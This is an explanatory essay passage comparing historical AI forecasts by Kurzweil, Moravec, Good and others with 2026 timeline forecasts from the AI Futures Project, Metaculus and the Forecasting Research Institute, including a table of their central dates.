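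The milestones have not come in the order he expected. Language models can learn from English text, help improve AI software and solve hard mathematical problems, but nobody has the general theory he thought would come first. He called this theory the critical bottleneck, though he allowed that people might build something superficially like the human-level machine without it.

He estimated his last milestone separately, from the cost of hardware. In 1985 he guessed that hardware equal to a brain cost $10 million. At the existing rate of improvement, 10,000 such machines, enough to match the whole computer science community, would cost $100 million by 2025. His equations then put the "infinity point" about 11 years later, around 2036. In an afterthought he wrote that his cost for one brain might be 3 to 10 times too low, but that he had probably overestimated the size of machine needed to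 match the community by at least as much.

Whether Kurzweil is right about the Turing test depends on the rules. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with both a person and a language model, then say which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73 per cent of the time when it had instructions to play a human character. Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass a harder version by 2029, in which three judges each interview every candidate for two hours.

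Kurzweil calculated his date of 2045 for the Singularity from hardware. He expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. People could build that much computing power without getting a billion times as much useful thought from it. His date could therefore be right by his own calculation even if the acceleration he described didn't happen.

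Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that machines were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected machines to match even the abilities on the peaks within half a century, or by about 2048. So far the order is right for chess, mathematics and physical skills, but machines have become able to hold conversations earlier than his picture suggests.

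### Do forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes?

Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired magazine, told Markoff that people who forecast a utopia always expect to live to see it, and he suspected wishful thinking. The criticism applies readily to Kurzweil, who hoped to achieve a form of immortality by transferring the contents of his brain to a computer and so needed the technology to arrive before he died. The roboticist Gary Bradski predicted that Kurzweil, "along with the rest of us", would die not long before the Singularity.

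Only some of the forecasts in the table fit Kelly's remark. Good was 61 in 1978, and Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029. But Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, Moravec will be nearly 100 when his flood is due to cover the peaks, and Solomonoff would have been 110 in 2036. Vinge, who died in 2024, could reasonably have hoped to see 2030, but his forecast was hardly wishful. He thought human extinction was possible and wrote that he would be more comfortable watching from a thousand years away.

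Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested a more precise version of the idea in "How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To" (2012). From a collection of 257 AI predictions, they took the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and compared each date with the forecaster's life expectancy. The dates did not cluster towards the end of the forecasters' lives. Instead, more than a third of forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing. Experts did this about as often as other people.

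This would explain why Kelly's remark seems true. Most people who forecast something 20 years ahead can expect to be alive then, whatever they hope for. Such a date is also close enough to be interesting and far enough away that nobody will check it soon. Good's first guess was 16 years ahead, and Kurzweil's forecast for the Turing test was 24 years ahead.

### The forecasts of 2026

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially and deliberately slowed development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50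 per cent.

They changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly due to AI. One assessment of one company is limited evidence for such a change, especially as Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

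The project's dates have moved later and then earlier. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, their scenario of a rapid takeoff, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year because AI might arrive decades after that year but not decades before it. That December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) dated the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

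In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. In November, however, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These results can both be true because the grades cover progress since the scenario began, while the November figure concerns how much AI is now speeding up further progress.

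The AI Futures Project uses a method like Moravec's to date the Automated Coder. It sets a target time horizon for coding and projects when models will reach it. If time horizons double every four months, a hundredfold error in the target moves the date by only about two years. But Moravec had a century of data, whereas METR's measurements go back only to 2019. Naam says the forecasters have often been "stunningly accurate", but he thinks records of real work at OpenAI and Google now contradict their projections.

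Two larger groups of forecasters give later dates. "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) presents the views of the institute's expert panel and of "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two questions about general AI, each with more than 1,700 forecasters. The Metaculus dates below are from July.

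| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company prefers AI researchers alone to the best human ones without AI | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a Turing test, a language test and a mathematics exam, and learns a difficult video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a longer Turing test and tests of knowledge and programming, and can direct a robot to assemble a model car | October 2032 |
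| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

None of these events requires a self-aware machine. The first is closest to Markoff's machine that designs better machines, but it covers only AI research, and such a system might be poor at building robots. Only the second Metaculus question requires physical skill. Forecasters can also date AI's consequences instead of its abilities. thezvi lists several such dates, including the point after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome. Lifland fears that people could lose control within 3 to 12 months, though this is not his central forecast.

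Different definitions explain only part of the gap. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The institute asked its panel about a similar event, yet the two dates are about twenty years apart.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from disagreement about the feedback loop. If AI researchers quickly produce better AI researchers, AI that can do every office job could follow within months of the first Superhuman AI Researcher. If experiments, chips and hard-to-check work slow them down, that could take decades. The forecasters also differ, as the AI Futures Project is a small team that studies rapid takeoffs, while the institute's panel is larger and more varied.

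The dates also depend on different conditions. The institute's median forecaster gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI existed. The median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40 per cent, or half of 80. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody slows development much, although The Indian Express reported that Amodei had called for a slowdown and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had supported him.

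The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, months before METR published its findings on Anthropic. It has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to expect the panel's next date to be earlier than 2050, but it is only weak evidence for 2027.
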